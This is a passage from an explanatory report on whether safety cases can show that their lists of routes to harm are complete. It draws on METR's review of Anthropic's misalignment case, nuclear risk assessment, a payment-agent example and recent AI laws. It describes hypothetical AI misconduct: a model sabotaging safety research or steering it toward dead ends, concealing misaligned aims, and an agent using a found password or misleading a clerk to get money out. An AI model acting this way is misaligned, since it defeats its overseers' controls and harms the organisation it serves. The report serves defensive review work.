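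METR had much better access than Google DeepMind's reviewers. It read the unredacted report, received unpublished evidence, and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about how it had trained the model. These questions uncovered a possible error that reading the published version would not have revealed. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

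METR's account of its process doesn't mention drawing up a separate list of routes. Its agreement has some value as the judgement of a well-informed organisation, but it provides little evidence of how well the search could find missing routes. An expert who reads nine sensible routes and finds the list adequate may have overlooked omissions, as the mechanics did when they looked at a shortened fault tree.

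Still, some of METR's objections bear on completeness. METR thought Anthropic paid too little attention to how a model could steer the direction of safety research, as opposed to doing assigned work badly. A model could slow a team down by persuading it to pursue an unpromising idea, without writing any faulty code. METR treated this as a minor gap within two of the listed routes. Someone else might count it as a tenth route, so the number of routes on a list is not a good measure of its coverage.

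METR also found that Anthropic had not explained how it rated the difficulty of the actions some routes require, mainly targeted sabotage of safety research and corruption of training data. METR considered this a significant issue, though not one that changed the conclusion. If those actions are easier than Anthropic thought, those routes belong further left in the table above, where the general facts give less protection. The difficulty of unlisted routes is also uncertain, because nobody has rated it.

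METR also questioned the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning. It thought the model might have learned to conceal misaligned aims without reasoning about them in writing, although it considered this unlikely. Many of Anthropic's arguments about individual routes rely on this claim, so an error in it would weaken several of them at once, along with the protection against unlisted routes. A reviewer therefore has to check how many of the nine arguments would still hold if a shared assumption were false.

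### A separate term for the routes outside the list

Anthropic's August 2026 report includes unlisted routes in its calculation. It splits the expected harm from misalignment into harm through the eight listed routes, harm that arises in any other way, and harm from misalignment that somebody deliberately engineered. The second term divided by the total corresponds to the unlisted share.

This is an improvement, because a reader can now see that the conclusion depends on the term being small. Anthropic rates it as low because it considers its threat modelling sufficient. It appears to base this mainly on having thought carefully about how misalignment could cause harm, on the eight routes covering what it could think of, and on having a strong case against each of them.

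A strong case against the eight routes lowers the first term. It lowers the middle term only if the same protections also work against other routes, which is the argument from general facts. The only other support is a search that found no more routes, and that is worth little without some evidence that the search would find a missing route. The blogger thezvi objects that we can learn little about an unforeseen danger from eight foreseen ones. The objection is fair, but it would be weaker if Anthropic could show that its searchers usually find hidden routes.

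Anthropic's record gives some reason for caution. In the same August report, the company disclosed the classifier gap, a channel it had not considered in its February analysis of weapons risk. This does not show that the misalignment list is incomplete, because the gap involved a different kind of harm and different staff may have worked on it. But it suggests that the company's threat modelling can miss things that are not especially obscure.

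The list's stability is harder to interpret. The list went from nine routes to eight and stayed at eight while the models became much more capable. The early list may have been good, or each new edition may have started from the previous one without anyone making a fresh list. A reviewer could distinguish these explanations by asking what Anthropic did to look for a ninth route and which candidates it rejected.

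### Questions for a reviewer

Questions that could end a review early come near the start of the list below. Google DeepMind's reviewers noted that, with closer contact, they could have quickly rejected the case and asked for the missing material before spending more time on the review. Many of their main concerns had come up when they first read the case.

1. **What decision depends on the claim?** A list in an exploratory paper needs less support than one that a company uses to release a model. Google DeepMind's reviewers could not tell which kind they had. If nobody will say, assume that a decision depends on it.

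2. **What exactly is the claim?** Copy out the sentence from the summary, the main text and any diagram, and see whether they agree. Google DeepMind's abstract has the model "almost certainly incapable" of the harm, while its diagram has "could not". Check also whether the developer claims to have every route, the likely ones or a representative selection, because a single missing route refutes only the first of these.

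3. **What is the scope?** Fill in the harm and its threshold, the actor, the resources, the boundary and the period. For the period, find out whether it limits the act or the harm. If an item is blank, ask the developer to fill it in. If that isn't possible, choose a value, state it, and apply it to your own examples as strictly as to the developer's.

4. **What routes can you find yourself?** Have each member of the review team write a list alone before anyone reads the developer's. Somebody who has already read it can still look for routes that avoid the shared component. Two hours of this will not find everything, but it will give the team something to compare.

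5. **What is the argument that nothing is missing?** It might be a partition, a method that goes through the system piece by piece, a search, or general protections that also cover unlisted routes. If there is no argument, record that as a finding, even if you can't name a missing route.

6. **How do the lists differ?** For each route that only you have, decide whether it is missing, falls outside the scope, or is part of a broader entry on the developer's list. For each route that only the developer has, ask why you missed it, since the answer may point to others that both of you missed.

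7. **Does every route really need the shared component?** Apply the five checks for substitutes, repetition, weak controls and outside help. Then see whether the claim is true only because of how the developer defined the component or the harm. If it is, find out what the definition leaves out.

8. **Do the cited sources support the list?** Read them for routes that the developer did not carry over. Where the developer cites its own threat modelling, ask to see it.

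9. **What changed since the last version?** Ask for the reason behind every route that the developer added, merged or removed. If the list stayed the same while the system changed, ask who looked for new routes and when.

10. **How good was the search?** Ask for the hours, the searchers' backgrounds, the information they had, and whether anyone tested them with hidden routes. If the developer can't provide this, treat "we found no others" as weak evidence.

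11. **Which assumptions do the separate arguments share?** Suppose each one is false in turn, and see how many routes would open. Anthropic's nine arguments depended heavily on three facts about the model, so this takes less work than checking every pair of arguments.

12. **What does the developer say about the routes it may have missed?** Look for an estimate of the unlisted share, the reason for it, and the name of whoever accepted the risk. The developer should also state what would make the claim expire. Anthropic's pilot includes conditions of this sort, such as a large improvement in a new model's reasoning, and on that basis it covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5.

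## Acting when completeness cannot be shown

A company may have to decide whether to keep using an AI system when nobody can show that the list of routes to a threat is complete. It can still choose safeguards that work against unlisted routes and set in advance when to review the list. The nuclear industry has worked this way for about fifty years, because a reactor can fail in more ways than anyone can list.

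### Fifty years of incomplete lists

In the early 1970s, US officials wanted an estimate of the overall risk of a major reactor accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the engineer Norman Rasmussen proposed to calculate the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures and add them up. Stephen Hanauer, a government adviser, accepted the plan but wondered whether they dared to attempt it yet. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, published the resulting *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975. Rasmussen's team picked out a fairly small number of accident sequences as the ones that mattered, so missing an important sequence would have made their estimate of the total risk too low.

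*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) reviewed the study and concluded that no fault tree or event tree can be complete in a mathematical sense. It said analysts should aim for reasonable assurance that they had omitted only small contributions to risk. For this purpose, it counted a contribution as significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more.

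That threshold allows a large omission, because if omitted sequences double the risk, the unlisted share is one half. Rasmussen's team had put the uncertainty in its results at a factor of five, which the reviewers thought too small, so a further factor of two was tolerable. The same omission would defeat a necessity claim, because by the remaining-risk formula, even a perfect block on the listed routes would leave half the risk.

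The reviewers disagreed about how much the study had missed. In the three years since its publication, nobody had found a new sequence that doubled the risk. Reactors had also run for several hundred reactor-years without an unlisted precursor of a major accident, except perhaps the fire at Browns Ferry. Some reviewers inferred that missing sequences could multiply the estimate by a small factor at most. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show that the combined probability of all sequences, known and unknown, was much lower than the limit set by experience alone. That limit was rather weak because, for example, 300 reactor-years without a core melt rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one in 100 reactor-years.

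In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. The industry's research institute, EPRI, defended the study's numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* estimates that they could not have been too optimistic by as much as a factor of four.

Lewis and colleagues had also complained that the NRC was neglecting some of the study's findings, including how much small coolant leaks and human error mattered. Two months after the NRC's statement, a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open, coolant escaped, and the operators made the accident worse by misdiagnosing it. This kind of accident was already on the list, so a more complete list would have been little use to a regulator that had not acted on the existing entries.

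### Known gaps and unknown ones

The NRC calls this problem "completeness uncertainty". *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the uncertainty that comes from contributors to risk that a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) leaves out. The guidance separates gaps that the analysts know about, such as a missing earthquake analysis for a plant, from gaps that nobody has recognised.

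A plant's owner can extend the model to cover a known gap, or carry out a bounding analysis, which assumes the worst credible outcome and shows that it would barely change the result. If the finance team had not studied payments in foreign currencies, it could look up how much the company pays that way. If the total is £3,000 a month, no route through those payments can lose £10,000 in a day.

A bounding analysis can only cover a gap that someone has identified. Drouin and colleagues also define a credible outcome as one that relevant experts could believe and that has a sound technical basis, which excludes anything the experts have not thought of. For unknown gaps, they rely on other methods, such as safety margins. NRC staff ask for less justification when the calculated risk is about a tenth of the limit or less, and for more as it approaches the limit. They also check that the owner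 will monitor the plant and quickly notice any decline in its performance.

A tenfold margin between the calculated risk and the agreed limit allows for a very incomplete list. The unlisted risk could be nine times the listed risk, or 90 per cent of the total, before the total reached the limit. But most arguments about catastrophic harm from AI have neither a calculated risk nor an agreed limit, so they cannot rely on such a margin.

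### Equipment that doesn't depend on the cause

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the emergency power supplies of the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant. It was larger than the plant's designers had allowed for. Without power, the plant lost cooling, and heat damaged three reactor cores. One possible response was to add bigger tsunamis to the list of hazards. The US nuclear industry also tried to prepare for a loss of power and cooling from any cause, through an approach called FLEX, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies".

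The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategies (FLEX) Implementation Guide* (2012) assumes that every reactor at a site has lost its mains power, its emergency generators and normal access to the water that carries away its heat. Staff first rely on the plant's installed equipment, then connect portable pumps and generators kept on site, and finally bring in equipment from elsewhere. The strategies protect functions, such as cooling the core, and are "not tied to any specific damage state". The same pump can therefore help after an earthquake, a flood or an event that no analyst considered.

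This approach is only partly independent of causes. The portable equipment has to survive the event, so planners still work from a list of hazards: earthquakes, floods, high winds, snow and extreme cold, and high temperatures. The current US rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*, requires owners to protect the equipment against natural events as severe as those the plant's designers assumed. A larger flood could in principle disable both the plant and the portable pumps. The Institute also assumes in its scenario that the station's battery-powered circuits still work, although flooding at Fukushima disabled batteries at some reactors.

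The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS 2014) gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) an example of how such a safeguard can fall short. Two decades earlier, the NRC had required some reactors to install strengthened vents to release pressure from the containment building in an emergency. After Fukushima, it emerged that the vents would not work in the kind of accident where they were most likely to be needed, and the NRC ordered owners to make them reliable. A safeguard has to work, and be tested, under the conditions that the harm creates.

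### Two measures for the payment example

Software can also have safeguards that do not depend on the route to harm. The company could allow the agent to take only actions on an approved list. This would block actions that nobody had considered, which a list of forbidden actions would let through. The company could also guard the last step of the harm. Every wrongful payment ends with money leaving the company, so a check at that point does not depend on how the payment came about.

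For the first measure, the company lets the agent read invoices, match them with orders, and edit suppliers' names and postal addresses. The software blocks everything else. For the second, a simple program compares each payment with three records the agent cannot edit: the account number the supplier confirmed, the order, and the delivery note. It releases the money only if all three match. In the table, each measure is tested separately.

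| Route | Permitted list | Check at release |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters a new payment | Stops it | Stops it, because no order matches |
| The agent raises an amount | Stops it | Stops it, because the amount differs from the order |
| The agent replaces an account number in the directory | Stops it, because the agent may edit only names and addresses | Stops it |
| The agent emails the clerk that a supplier has changed banks | Stops it, because email is not on the list | Stops it, unless the clerk can change the confirmed number |
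| The agent uses a clerk's password that it found in a shared file | Misses it if the software enforces the list on the agent's account only | Stops it, unless the password also opens the three records |
| The agent orders something on a company credit card | Stops it, if the agent cannot reach the card details | Misses it, because the money leaves another way |

The third row shows how easily a permitted list can go wrong. The agent's job includes maintaining the supplier directory, so a manager writing the list in a hurry would probably include "edit the supplier directory". That entry would permit the route that cost the company its money. The list helps because somebody has to approve each entry, and a manager asked to approve "change suppliers' account numbers" is more likely to see the danger. An entry such as "run any command" or "send any message" permits more routes than a manager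 could check, and an organisation that approves it has largely abandoned the method.

Lists of permitted actions also block legitimate work. When a supplier moves abroad and the agent can't record its new tax number, somebody will ask for an exception, and the company may grant dozens in a year. It helps if exceptions expire automatically, because otherwise the list will grow until it permits nearly everything.

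The check at release is a small version of what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for AI in general. They think engineers cannot yet understand AI components well enough to show that these will rarely fail, so they recommend surrounding the components with simpler guards, including some conventional software that can be verified thoroughly. Engineers can then have strong assurance in the whole system while assuming little about the AI. They have treated bought-in software of uncertain origin in much the same way.

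A check at the last step also helps against an adversary that tries again after a failure, because any route that ends in an ordinary bank payment still has to pass that check.

### Layers, limits and detection

No single measure in the table stops everything, so it makes sense to use several that fail for different reasons. Suppose two checks each miss 10 per cent of wrongful payments. If their misses are independent, only 1 per cent get past both. If half of each check's misses come from a shared cause, more than 5 per cent do. The shared cause could be a record that both checks read. For example, if the program at release and the accountant who reviews payments each month both take account numbers from the supplier directory, one false entry there defeats both. To find out whether two measures share a cause of failure, the company can list the data, staff and software that each one needs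 and look for items on both lists.

The company can plan for some route to work by limiting the damage. It could cap payments at £25,000 a day and keep only a week's money in the account that pays suppliers. The cap works even if the company doesn't know the route, but the total loss also depends on how long the problem lasts. The company could lose £525,000 if it finds out only when an unpaid supplier complains after 21 working days, but £50,000 if it finds out in two days. Shortening the delay may be less disruptive than lowering the cap, which would also hold up large genuine payments.

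AI developers can use limits in the same way. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it restricts how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models. A large model is a very large file, so copying it over the network takes long enough for somebody to notice, whichever weakness the thief used to get in. The limit does not stop an employee from carrying a copy out on a disk.

To find out within two days, the company can look for the harm directly. It could send every supplier a daily note of what it has paid them and ask them to report any payment that has not arrived. This would expose the bank-details route even if nobody at the company had thought of it. But it wouldn't expose a payment to a fictitious supplier, because there would be nobody to report the money missing. The company needs a different check for that, such as comparing payments with goods in the warehouse. It needs to examine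 its detection methods as carefully as its list of routes, by asking who would notice each type of wrongful payment and how soon.

Detecting a failure after it happens is much less useful when nobody can reverse the harm. Bloomfield and Rushby say that resilience, by which they mean recovering and adapting after a failure, suits new technologies where some failures are acceptable but does not directly apply to existential or irreversible risks. For those risks, they would use the same techniques to detect near misses and give early warning.

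### Does this only move the problem?

A sceptic can object that each of these measures replaces one completeness claim with another. The company no longer has to know every route to a wrongful payment, but it has to know every way around the permitted list, every way money can leave, and every cause that could disable two layers at once. FLEX has the same weakness, because planners no longer need to list every cause of a power failure but still need to know everything that could destroy the portable pumps.

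The objection is correct, but the new list may be much easier to check. Money can leave the company through perhaps three bank accounts, two credit cards, a payroll service and some standing arrangements that let others collect money. The company's banks can send a list of these, whereas nobody can send a list of everything an agent might do to bring about a payment. An auditor can then check a year of statements for outgoing payments that the banks' list does not explain. The new list also changes less often, since opening a bank account takes paperwork, while a clerk can, without telling anyone, change a habit that an agent could exploit.

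A company should therefore ask where the entries on the new list would come from. Moving the problem probably helps if they come from a bank, a physical inventory or the software that enforces permissions, but the company may gain very little if the same people have to think them up.

The reply works less well when the harm has no definite last step. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a guard needs well-defined safety requirements, because otherwise it can't detect that something has gone wrong. A program can compare an account number with a record, but it can't reliably tell whether an AI system's advice is steering a safety team towards a useless project, or whether staff depend on the system too much. The routes to these harms are also among the hardest to list. The remaining options are to limit reliance on the system, to keep people able to do the work without it, or not to use it for that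 purpose.

### Keeping the list open

Whatever measures the company chooses, its list will go out of date. Ziosi and colleagues' survey, a standard one in the field, offers little help with this because it leaves out monitoring and review to keep its scope manageable. The rules for reviewing the list can be fairly simple.

The claim should have an expiry date on which it lapses unless somebody renews it. A review date is weaker, because the old claim stays in force if the review does not happen. The time between renewals should depend on how often the system changes. If the company alters the agent's permissions every six weeks, eight or nine alterations will happen between annual renewals.

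Some events should reopen the list before that date:

- **The system becomes more capable.** The team goes back to the routes it once rejected as too difficult for the agent.
- **The system gets a new tool or permission.** If the agent can now edit delivery notes, it can falsify one of the records on which the check at release depends.
- **An incident happens by an unlisted route**, whether at this company or at another with a similar system.
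- **The company adds or removes a safeguard.** A safeguard can close an easy route and make a harder one attractive.
- **People change how they work.** A clerk might stop telephoning suppliers because the new program "already checks that".

People forget to report events like these, so the company should automate what it can. The software that grants permissions can open a review whenever somebody changes the agent's access. The company needs to name someone to watch for incidents at other companies. It also has to decide beforehand what happens to the agent while the list is open. For example, it could suspend the new permission until the review ends. If the agent carries on as before, reopening the list gives no protection during the review. The expiry date is still necessary because the list of triggering events may be incomplete.

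A log of surprises can show whether the list is getting better. Staff record anything the agent does that the list gave them no reason to expect, including harmless things. If the agent asks a supplier for a second copy of an invoice, for example, no money is lost, but the company learns that the agent can write to suppliers. For each surprise, the team records whether a listed route covers it and whether it needs the shared component. Five new surprises every month suggest that the list describes the system poorly. A fall to zero could mean that the list is good or that staff have stopped recording surprises, so somebody can occasionally stage a harmless one and check whether it reaches the log. Lewis and colleagues wanted the nuclear industry to do something similar by analysing potentially significant precursors as they appeared and having the analyses peer reviewed.

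Finally, the company can word the claim so that a single new route does not make it false. Instead of "The agent cannot cause a wrongful payment without a finance login", it could write: "On 1 October 2026, after 400 hours of searching by two teams, every route we know of to a wrongful payment above £10,000 needs the agent's finance login. We expect that there are others. This statement lapses on 1 April 2027, or earlier if the agent's permissions change." This wording is less reassuring, and a manager who reads it will probably ask what would happen if the agent found one of those other routes. The company needs the cap and the check at release to answer that.

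### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks that come from the models' most advanced capabilities. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025.

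Developers who sign the Code's safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a structured process to identify others, by compiling a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, taking account of incidents and near misses. They develop scenarios for each risk they identify, and their tests must include open-ended ones that look for unexpected behaviour. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must allow a safety margin for uncertainty, which is close to the NRC's approach to unknown gaps.

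The Code also requires a developer's report on a model to state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The developer must update the report when it has reason to think that something has seriously undermined the justification. The Code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities, access to new tools, and a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. A developer must also send an update on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions. The Code doesn't require anyone to show that the list of risks or scenarios is complete.

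California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how they reduce that risk, and what would make them update the framework. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

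The California law limits what a developer has to look for. A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable" and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with certain weapons, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. Severe harm caused by staff relying too much on a model would probably fall outside all three. The law also defines a critical safety incident narrowly, so many of the harmless surprises that belong in a company's log would not have to be reported to the state.

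New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it broadly follows the California law but generally gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Both states put more weight on whether developers publish their methods and follow them than on how thoroughly they search. A developer could probably comply with either law without looking for unlisted routes, as long as it had not promised to do so in its framework.
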